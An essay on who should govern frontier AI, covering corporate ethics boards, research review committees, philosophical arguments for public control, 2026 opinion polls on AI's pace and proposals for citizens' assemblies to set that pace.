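Critics use the term "ethics washing" for adopting ethical principles or committees mainly to improve a company's image. Axon's announcement of armed drones, weeks after its board had voted against even a trial, is strong evidence for the charge. But the board was not purely decorative, since it had earlier persuaded Axon to give up facial recognition, and board members' resignations embarrassed the company enough to halt the drones. Facial recognition may have been easy to give up, though, because the technology was not yet reliable enough for police cameras.

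A fair test is whether a company changes course when its ethics committee objects to something profitable. Outsiders can apply this test only if they know what the committee advised. Former members of Axon's ethics board published the reasons for their vote only after they had resigned, and the public learned of the OpenAI council's objections from the press. A right to publish its advice would make even a purely advisory board more useful, and would be a small burden on a company that intended to listen.

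The opposite complaint is that committees delay valuable work and answer to nobody. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) submitted one low-risk study for review at 43 clinics for American veterans. One clinic's board exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too dangerous. The process took 19 months and about 4,680 hours of staff time, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Since the boards were all judging the same study, most of this effort probably did little to protect anyone.

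A rule requiring a committee's approval can block research even after the committee is gone. The American board that proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research lost its mandate in 1980, but federal rules still required its approval before the government could fund IVF research. The government funded none until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Private clinics, meanwhile, continued to offer IVF without national limits.

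These delays came from duplicated reviews and a badly written rule, both of which legislators can avoid. Most applicants to the Stanford review had to write little more than a page, and none of the researchers who answered the survey refused to go through the review again. A single committee with a deadline would also cause less delay than 43 working separately. But the committee would need the power to extend that deadline if a company withheld evidence, or the company could win approval by waiting.

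The complaint about accountability is harder to answer. The federal rules give researchers no right to appeal against a review board's rejection. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central organisation could oversee the boards of several AI companies, but someone would have to oversee that organisation. The HFEA is more clearly accountable. A minister appoints its members, it records its meetings, and it reports to Parliament every year. Eight of the 12 members at one recent meeting were lay people, according to minutes in its July 2026 papers (HFEA, 2026). Voters who dislike the 14-day limit can elect MPs who will change it.

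The Nuffield Council also consulted the public directly for its proposal to extend that limit, including at a citizens' summit of 110 people. Smajdor objects that promises of medical benefits swayed the public, and that those promises came from the scientists who stand to gain most from a longer limit.

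## Why should the public have a say?

Voters can replace the politicians who set Britain's limit on embryo research, but not the leaders of AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked Dario Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Philosophers have given several reasons why this matters, though some of these reasons support less public control than campaigners want.

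### Meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies also talk about democracy, but often mean something else by it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings:

- Democratising use means making AI available to more people, as Microsoft promised to do by building it into every application.
- Democratising development means helping more people to build or modify models, for example by letting anyone download them.
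- Democratising profits means spreading the money more widely, through taxes or a "windfall clause". A company that adopted such a clause would have to donate much of its profit in any year when it earned more than, say, 1% of the world's economic output.
- Democratising governance means giving more people influence over whether, how and by whom AI is developed and used.

Wider access to AI can conflict with public control over it. An AI tool for discovering drugs is useful to a fairly small group of researchers, but others could use it to find new poisons. If citizens voted to restrict the tool, they would gain control over AI but lose some access to it. Seger and colleagues give priority to control over decisions, because wider access has democratic value only if the people it affects want it. When a company gives away powerful models, its users still have no influence over when it trains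 the next one.

### Four arguments for public control

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Affected interests | People should have a say in decisions that affect their important interests. Frontier AI could affect everyone's. | Everyone should have a say in those decisions. |
| Risk | Anyone who imposes a serious risk on others owes them a justification they could accept. AI companies may be imposing such a risk on everyone. | The people exposed, or their representatives, should judge whether the risk is justified. |
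| Domination | Nobody should live under another's unchecked power. AI companies can decide by themselves whether to endanger everyone. | The public needs a way to check them. |
| Better judgement | Important decisions should go to those likely to judge well. On some questions, large and varied groups judge better than a few experts. | The public should decide those questions. |

### Who counts as affected

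*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates the first argument with a novel in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others worse storms. People outside the United States have no lawful way to influence him, but according to the principle, they should. A company that starts a dangerous training run puts foreigners in much the same position.

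In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say, this must include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. That would give almost everyone in the world a say in almost everything. He rejects including only the people a decision actually affects, because who they are depends on what is decided. For example, Britain might vote on whether to give 5% of its national income to its former African colonies. If only Britons voted and they refused, nothing would change for Africans, who would then seem never to have deserved a vote.

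Many philosophers think this goes too far. Robert Dahl, a political scientist who thought the principle was probably the best available, noticed that it supported a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in American elections. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries between groups of decision-makers. Angell and Huseby (2020) point out that any complete version of the principle must also specify which interests count and whether a merely possible effect is enough.

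This difficulty is much smaller for frontier AI. If a training run could lead to a catastrophe that kills everyone, then everyone's most important interest is at stake. The principle is much harder to apply to a new chatbot feature.

The public could have a say without everyone getting a vote. Fung and Gray describe weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a requirement that decision-makers review how their choices affect outsiders. Some versions would give more influence to people with more at stake, but that would be hard to do fairly for the pace of AI, since young people have more to lose from a catastrophe and old people have more to lose from a delay.

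### Imposing risk on strangers

People often impose small risks on one another without asking permission, as drivers do to pedestrians. If everyone had to agree to every risk, one person could block any activity that carries one. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) therefore proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, since most pedestrians also benefit from vehicles, and elected governments set speed limits and require drivers to carry insurance.

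Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that an industrial site should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. The lower end of Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is 10%. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 1 in 200 a year, or 50 times the British limit.

A company cannot justify a risk to everyone just by showing that its own calculation favours going ahead, because that calculation includes its profits and its own view of how much a stranger's life is worth. The comparison does not prove that the risk is unacceptable, since Amodei's estimate could be far too high and AI might save many more lives than a chemical plant could.

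A public decision is weaker than consent, because people who lose the vote also bear the risk. The advantage of a vote is that the people who lose had the same chance as everyone else to influence the result and can try to reverse it later.

### Power without a check

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. In his example, a slave with a kind master may do as he likes for years, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit calls this domination, which means that someone has the power to interfere in another person's choices and that person cannot control the power. However kind the master is, the domination ends only when there is a check on his power.

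On this view, good intentions at an AI company are not enough. Anthropic withdrew its promise of an unconditional pause without needing anyone else's permission. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI must be governed by "legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) replies in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for building machines to replace people. Amodei may sincerely want a check on his power, but until one exists, the public depends on his restraint.

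The domination argument fits some harms better than others. A company that risks causing an accident is not trying to control anyone, so a critic could call it reckless without accusing it of domination. Domination is easier to see in the power to decide for everyone, without appeal, whether to take that risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) makes a related complaint, that people who live with these systems have "no exit and no voice". Making it easy to switch products would let users leave a bad chatbot, but it would not let anyone escape a catastrophe.

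The public can check power by means other than elections. Pettit emphasizes people's ability to contest decisions, for instance in court. The McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* proposes public hearings before a school district buys a grading algorithm, and a right for people to appeal a model's assessments of them. The domination argument also applies to governments. If a president whom no court or legislature could restrain controlled AI, people would still be dominated.

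People seem to value being able to change a decision even when they leave it as it is. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, discuss an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among group members. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. People may have valued having a say, or they may have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's division was already the best.

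### Whether many people judge better than a few

Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who helped propose a global citizens' assembly on AI, defends democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013) by arguing that it tends to make good decisions. Part of her case is a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet. It applies when a question has two possible answers and each person judges independently with the same chance of being right. The table shows how often the majority is right under these conditions.

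| Each person's chance of being right | 11 people | 101 people |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |

Errors tend to cancel out in a large group if people are right more often than not. If they are usually wrong, a larger group does worse. Errors also don't cancel out when everyone makes the same mistake for the same reason, such as believing the same misleading news report.

Landemore's argument relies more on diversity. Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors discuss a murder case. One juror grew up around knife fights and knows how people hold a switchblade, while another notices marks on a witness's nose that suggest she needs glasses. No juror could have reached the verdict alone, and nobody could have known in advance whose experience would matter.

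The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) tested a similar idea with simulated problem-solvers. Each used its own method to search for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. A team of the ten best searchers did slightly worse than a team of ten chosen at random, because the best used similar methods and got stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem Hong and Page built on this idea nearly assumes its conclusion. The theorem also requires every member of the group to be able to make some progress on the problem.

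That condition matters for AI because most people cannot tell whether a model is deceiving its evaluators, and a hundred of them would do no better. But nurses, teachers and small-business owners know things about the effects of a fast rollout that engineers do not. Daly (2026) says in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that a teacher deciding whether a tool belongs in the classroom has as good a reason to weigh in as the people who built it. Landemore's argument therefore supports public judgement about consequences and priorities much more than about whether a particular model is safe.

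### Rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks voters' ignorance is a reason to give them less power. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he points out that one vote almost never changes the result of a national election, so voters have little reason to study the issues or question their own biases, even though their mistakes affect everyone. He argues that citizens shouldn't have to accept high-stakes political decisions made this way, just as a defendant shouldn't have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence.

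Brennan suggests experimenting with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. A country might require voters to pass a test, give extra votes to informed citizens, or let a council of informed citizens veto laws. Such a council could block an AI moratorium that it considered badly informed.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. His reply to an expert who claims power on the basis of knowledge is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient can agree that a doctor knows best and still refuse treatment. Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who counts as an expert.

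Estlund also warns that any test for knowledge may select people who share a bias. An educated group might be richer than the rest of the country, for example, and underestimate what poorer people need. His objection applies to AI to some extent, since many frontier researchers own shares in their companies and experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is.

Brennan could reply that a biased expert may still do less damage than an ignorant majority. Estlund defends democracy partly because he expects it to do better than chance. He does not think fairness alone is enough, since a coin toss is also fair. Voters who know nothing about AI would therefore be a problem for his view too.

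Brennan argues that jurors, and others who hold power over people, must be competent and act in good faith. Jurors who stood to earn billions from one verdict would not qualify, and AI companies have a similar conflict of interest. His argument therefore supports, at most, letting independent experts set the pace. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, argues that even a good epistocracy would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally worthwhile together. That loss is real, but it probably would not justify giving the public control if experts were much better at preventing a catastrophe.

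Citizens' assemblies rely on the fact that people have less reason to stay uninformed in a small group, where each vote matters more and members have time to hear evidence.

### Does using AI count as consent?

The October 2025 statement against superintelligence accused companies of proceeding without broad public consent, according to Fortune (2025). Greg Beato, however, argues that people show their consent by using the products. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and they signed up voluntarily.

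The journalist Sigal Samuel disputed the idea that people consent to AI development by using AI products in a Vox article, *AI companies are trying to build god. Shouldn't they get our permission first?* (2024). Consent normally has to be informed, she argues, and many users know little about the technology's costs. It also has to be free, but some people use AI because they fear falling behind at work. Even a well-informed and willing user has agreed only to use a particular product, not to an attempt to build a system more capable than any human.

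Samuel's last point is the strongest. Workplace pressure does not always make a choice invalid, since people also learn to drive because their jobs require it, and companies could tell users more about the downsides. But even well-informed users who buy a subscription have not approved a different and more dangerous project. Users also cannot consent for anyone else. Those first 100 million users were little more than 1% of the world's population. Any catastrophe would affect the rest too, and users could not protect themselves by cancelling their subscriptions.

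Markets give people some influence, because a company that loses customers has less money for research. Daly describes this influence as limited to choosing among the options on a screen, with no say in what those options are.

### What a majority might sacrifice

Suppose a faster rollout of AI would give 60 out of every 100 voters $1,000 each and put the other 40 out of work, losing each of them $10,000. If people vote for their own interests, a majority will vote for the rollout, even though it gains $60,000 in total and the minority loses $400,000.

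According to Fung and Gray, the political philosopher Anna Stilz objects to the affected-interests principle because a vote does little for a group that is always outnumbered, such as the Navajo in the United States, and rights may protect its members better. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley fears a version of democracy in which the majority treats its own values as the true ones and pushes everyone else to go along.

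Foreigners are even worse off because they have no vote. An American majority could choose a fast pace for national power, and the rest of the world would share the danger.

People who are not yet born cannot vote. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that this does not require us to include future people, because nothing we do can affect those who live several generations from now. If he is right, leaving them out does not make a decision less democratic. But then the principle also cannot explain why it would be bad to prevent all future generations from existing. Anyone who thinks it would be bad needs a separate reason to protect future people, and perhaps an institution to represent them.

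These objections show that majority rule needs limits, such as constitutional rights, courts and compensation for people who lose their jobs, but not that companies would do better. A company's board has no duty to represent foreigners or future people either, and it can impose losses on a majority as well as a minority.

### Does AI need its own democracy?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) rejects the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He gives five reasons, published ten months before ChatGPT appeared, which have different force when applied to frontier AI.

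His first reason is that AI does not need this kind of legitimation. That seems right for a program that predicts when a factory machine will break down, which has no authority over citizens. It is less convincing for a technology that may endanger everyone or change how a country is governed. Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal argue in the Ash Center's *AGI and Democracy* (2024) that artificial general intelligence could disrupt politics and the economy more than any earlier innovation. They therefore think a democracy should decide whether to allow it at all, not only which safety rules it must follow.

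Himmelreich also considers public participation redundant, because governments already regulate what AI does. Existing law does cover much of the discrimination in hiring and many faulty medical devices. But frontier companies can do their riskiest work before release, when even the EU's AI Act largely does not apply. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield told the Rockefeller Foundation in 2023 that AI was being governed "only inside the companies developing it". She proposed a national register of powerful models, so that governments would at least know who was building them. This gap is a reason for more government action, but not necessarily for more public participation, because ordinary legislation could create the register.

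Participation takes time and money, and Himmelreich argues that these demands lead to injustice. People with two jobs are less likely to attend a hearing than people with free afternoons. If 260 million American adults each spent an hour on a single decision, they would use about as much time as 130,000 people working full-time for a year. An assembly of 100 people meeting for six eight-hour days would use 4,800 hours, or less than two and a half years of one person's work. The objection is therefore much stronger against consulting everyone about every product than against consulting a small group about a few very large decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the same concern and recommends indirect democratic oversight instead.

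He also objects that a focus on participation is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own. For example, participants may concentrate on the system in front of them and overlook people outside the room. A national assembly on frontier AI could easily overlook people in other countries. But company executives can be short-sighted too, and an assembly can at least call witnesses to speak for those who are absent.

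Finally, Himmelreich thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. If an algorithm unfairly rejects Black applicants, they need a law against discrimination and a court to enforce it, not a seat on a design committee. But part of the complaint about frontier AI is that a few people are taking a risk on everyone's behalf without the authority to do so. Better laws could reduce the risk, but someone with the authority to decide for everyone would have to write them.

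Himmelreich would make existing government institutions more democratic, particularly the agencies that carry out the law, rather than leave AI to companies. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues reject eight common arguments against democratisation but note that people still disagree about what the word means. Much of the dispute disappears if democratisation means that elected legislatures and accountable agencies control the most dangerous decisions. Himmelreich's objections remain strong against more ambitious plans, such as the local AI councils proposed in *The Right to AI* (2025), at least if those councils tried to oversee frontier models.

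### Goals, risk and technical detail

Voters can have a say over AI without deciding how to train a model. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) that citizens should choose the aims of society, while legislators and experts work out how to achieve them. Kitcher argues for a similar division in science. For AI, citizens or their representatives could decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, what benefits would justify it, and who must prove that a new model is safe enough.

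Aims and technical details are not always easy to separate. Suppose companies build 100 models, ten of which are dangerous, and a regulator can choose between two tests. The lenient test misses three dangerous models and wrongly holds back five safe ones. The strict test misses only one but holds back 30 safe ones. Engineers can measure these error rates, but whether stopping two more dangerous models is worth delaying 25 more safe ones depends on how bad an accident would be and how much people would lose by waiting. If the engineers choose the test alone, they also decide how much risk the public will bear. To avoid this, they would need to present both options, with their likely consequences, to someone who answers to the public.

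## What do citizens want, and can they decide well?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Polls are less informative about how long a delay people want or what they would give up for it, because respondents answer in seconds without hearing evidence. Groups of citizens who study a question for longer can give more precise answers. One such group settled a dispute over genetic engineering in the 1970s, and AI companies have tried shorter versions of this process since 2022.

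### Polls on speed

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

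*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports this result alongside polls by Quinnipiac University, CBS News, The Economist and Fox News.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Too fast, or should slow or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or move faster in developing powerful AI? | 77% |
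| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% |
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% |

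The margins of error are between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone cannot explain a range of 22 points. Quinnipiac and CBS asked similar questions about a week apart and got the highest and lowest figures. But Quinnipiac's options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave people a reason for the delay and an end point. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll.

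Some people also have no settled opinion. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view, while 16% were not sure. When a poll doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer, many such people pick a side.

Party loyalty seems to matter more than it did. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82% and 59%, widening the gap from 5 points to 23. President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September. The October poll covered only registered voters, and figures for each party are less precise than the totals, but the change is large. A party leader may be able to reduce Republican support for slower development fairly easily.

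AI has also been a low priority for most voters. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned it. The incidents of 2026 made the subject more prominent, but people who tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast may still base their votes on other issues, such as food prices.

None of the five questions covered how long a delay should last, so someone who answered "too fast" might want a six-week pause or a permanent ban. The pollsters also asked little about trade-offs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could call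 every goal important, so these answers don't show what they would give up.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Quinnipiac did mention a drawback in its poll, and found that 86% would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured a pause in both AI development and data centre construction. Someone who mainly dislikes data centres could support that pause without worrying about dangerous models.

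### Who people trust to decide

Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the politicians who might regulate them. In the Pew survey that compared the public with AI experts, 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more.

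People trust scientists more, though only up to a point. In a Pew survey from late 2024, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, but only 51% wanted them to take an active part in policy debates. Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,128 adults and found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI for safety. Three of the researchers behind a 2020 survey write in The Conversation that about 65% of respondents agreed that the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology, while 28% agreed that scientists should be free to do research without consulting the public. Together, these answers suggest that many Americans want experts to measure the risks and someone else to decide what to do about them.

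Britons are more willing to rely on the state. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 3,513 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (2025), 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The question was about products already in use, so the answers are weak evidence of whether Britons want new models to be trained more slowly.

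Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. When Pew polled 25 countries in spring 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to do this effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. An arrangement that Indians accept might therefore have little legitimacy in Greece.

### The lay board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments that required the second-strictest level of containment. Some Harvard biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with the university, held public hearings. In July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend experiments at the two strictest levels for three months. The council later extended the moratorium, and both universities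 complied.

The city manager appointed a review board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist. Its chair was Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. The other members included a doctor, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a philosopher of science and a community activist. Over about four months they spent more than 100 hours hearing evidence and deliberating. They questioned scientists from both sides and held a mock trial between supporters and opponents of the research.

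In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the National Institutes of Health guidelines, with extra safeguards. Laboratories would have to train their staff, check their bacteria for unexpected resistance to antibiotics, and include a community representative on their safety committees. A new city committee would oversee the laboratories. The board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

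The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance on February 7, 1977, seven months after the moratorium began. The ordinance, the first American local law on recombinant DNA, banned experiments at the strictest containment level. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. Unlike the federal guidelines, the law also applied to companies. It did not drive the industry away. Biogen, an early biotechnology company, opened laboratories in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became a world centre of the industry, though much of that success is due to its universities.

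The board is good evidence that laypeople can understand a technical dispute well enough to regulate it. Its members reached a conclusion close to that of the government's experts, and they noticed a gap in the rules for private companies. A critic could reply that the experts had already done most of the work, and that the research turned out to be safer than people feared.

Conditions in Cambridge were also easier than they would be for frontier AI. University scientists published their methods, so the board needed little confidential information, and the experiments were on hold while it deliberated. Harvard had not yet built its laboratory and lost little from the delay. The council could turn the board's advice into law. However, the city manager had picked the board's members, so their agreement does not show what a representative group would have decided.

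### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. The most widely supported statements became a "constitution" that Anthropic used to train an experimental model. About half of this constitution overlapped with the company's own version, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible.

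Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the experimental model was less biased in some respects than a model trained on Anthropic's rules. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on being accessible to people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. But a small internal team and some outside experts wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026. In a single week in 2025, Anthropic had also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI, but the users never discussed the questions with one another.

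In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods for deciding how AI should behave. One team produced *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), an attempt to let a wider community help set the agenda. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to the scale OpenAI could support. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and changed parts of the document that describes how the models should behave.

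Meta organised the largest discussions. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants. In the 2023 forum, most participants accepted chatbots that seem human or remember past conversations, as long as users know. Neither AI forum is publicly known to have changed a Meta product.

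All these exercises were about how AI should behave, not how soon a company should train its next model, and none is known to have changed a release date. The companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. According to a summary of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, online participation can produce engagement without real influence unless an institution commits to acting on the results.

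A Taiwanese assembly had more effect because the government wanted a law. In 2024, scammers were using AI to make fake ads in which famous people, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, seemed to recommend investments. The ministry led by Audrey Tang texted 200,000 random phone numbers, and a lottery chose 447 of the volunteers to match the population. The assembly proposed labelling unsigned ads as probable scams, making platforms pay for victims' losses, and slowing services that refused to comply. Tang says that 85% of the assembly agreed and that the rest could accept the result.

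Parliament passed a law within about four months. Tang reports that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. Tang was the responsible minister and no comparison group exists, so the law's effect is uncertain. The participants had an easier task than an assembly on frontier AI would, because almost only the scammers and platforms stood to lose from the measures.

### A global assembly on pace

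In their September 2026 essay, Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI. They describe the problem as a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate only if it trusts the others to do the same. Embedded evaluators would supply part of that trust. But they argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the companies engage them and they apply the companies' own risk thresholds. The assembly would therefore act as the trusted witness, so it would have to represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

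In an earlier proposal, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) suggested that the United Nations convene an assembly of citizens chosen by lot. Separate bodies would design the assembly and former members would help govern it, which would make it harder for the United Nations to control the result.

Choosing a global citizens' assembly by lottery is feasible. The organisers of a 2021 climate assembly drew 100 places by lot from a map of the world's population. Local groups found candidates in each place, and a second lottery picked the members, who came from 49 countries and deliberated online for 68 hours. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes plans for a permanent institution that would also begin with climate. In 2026 a campaign called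 the Citizens' Track on AI asked the United Nations to include citizens' deliberation in its talks on AI.

If seats matched population, a global assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from China and 4 from the United States, which is home to most frontier companies. Many Americans would probably object to that. Members from China might also be unable to criticise their government safely, in which case American companies would have little reason to trust what the assembly reported.

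The assembly could set different speeds for different kinds of AI. In *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang (2026) says that tools known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for systems no one can understand should go to safe uses instead. Members could therefore decide which kinds of system to delay, and what evidence would justify ending the delay.

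### Who controls the agenda

The 22-point gap between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls illustrates how much whoever writes the question can influence the answer. When France convened 150 citizens on climate policy in 2019, the government asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40%, a target they had not chosen. An AI assembly asked to decide how to slow AI development would likewise be unable to consider whether slowing it was wise.

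The choice of experts matters just as much, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies. The Cambridge board dealt with a similar problem by hearing scientists on both sides. A global assembly could let companies and their critics each nominate witnesses, and let members call additional witnesses.

Voting rules can also decide the result. Tang explains that the Taiwanese participants met at online tables of ten, and a proposal went forward only if everyone at the table could live with it. This kept out the most drastic ideas. Suppose 80% of participants could accept a moratorium on large training runs and nobody changed their mind. Only about 11% of tables, or about 5 of the 44, would have no objector and put the idea forward. The same rule would block a proposal for no limits. The rule suits a dispute with a sensible middle position, but it could hide majority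 support for a measure that only works if it is drastic.

### Speed and secrecy

The French assembly took seven weekends over nine months. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is right, Anthropic would make as much progress in nine months as it once did in 18. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* describes deliberation as a way to slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate. That works if companies wait for the answer, as Harvard did, but otherwise members would be discussing models that newer ones had already replaced.

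One remedy is for an assembly to decide before an emergency. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that an assembly could set the limits within which officials may act quickly, and assemblies could later review whether institutions behaved properly. For example, members might decide in advance that a company must halt a training run if its model escapes a test environment twice. Evaluators could then report the second escape within hours, and the assembly would not need to reconvene.

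Landemore's essay from August 2026 offers a faster start. Chatbots that already reach about a billion people a month would ask users what they want from AI, and draft principles could be ready within months. Online group discussions would then improve the draft, and local, national and global assemblies could later replace it. The drawback is that companies would collect and summarise the public's views on their own future. Landemore accepts that the companies' models are not neutral, and cites an Economist investigation that found models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries.

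Secrecy would also be a problem, because a company that redacts its evaluators' findings would be reluctant to show the same evidence to 100 strangers from dozens of countries. American courts have faced a similar problem and let jurors see classified evidence without a security clearance, but those jurors are all American citizens and a judge controls what they see.

To decide how much risk is acceptable, members need to know how likely an accident is, how bad it could be and how sure the evaluators are. They may not need most of the companies' secrets, such as technical details that would help a competitor. But they would have to trust the evaluators' summary, so they should be able to question evaluators from more than one organisation and learn when a company has withheld something.

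### Giving the verdict force

Landemore compares the principles her August process would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and campaigners cite the declaration, and those who violate it damage their reputations, even though no court can enforce it. She adds that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for buying chips.

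Reputation alone is a weak sanction, and Landemore concedes that many signatories violate the declaration daily. The declaration also took decades to gain its present influence, whereas a limit on the pace of AI would have to work within months. Restrictions on chips would be much stronger, but the United States and its allies control most of the supply. If the US government opposed a slowdown, it would be unlikely to punish its own companies for refusing one.

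National citizens' assemblies have had more success when a government has given them a clear route to a decision. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The French president promised to forward his assembly's 149 climate proposals unfiltered, then rejected three of them, and parliament weakened others. In 2021 the assembly's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

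The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the focus on temporary groups such as citizens' assemblies and argues for studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. On this view, an assembly's weakness is that it disbands after making its recommendations, whereas a trade union or political party can keep pressing a government that ignores them.

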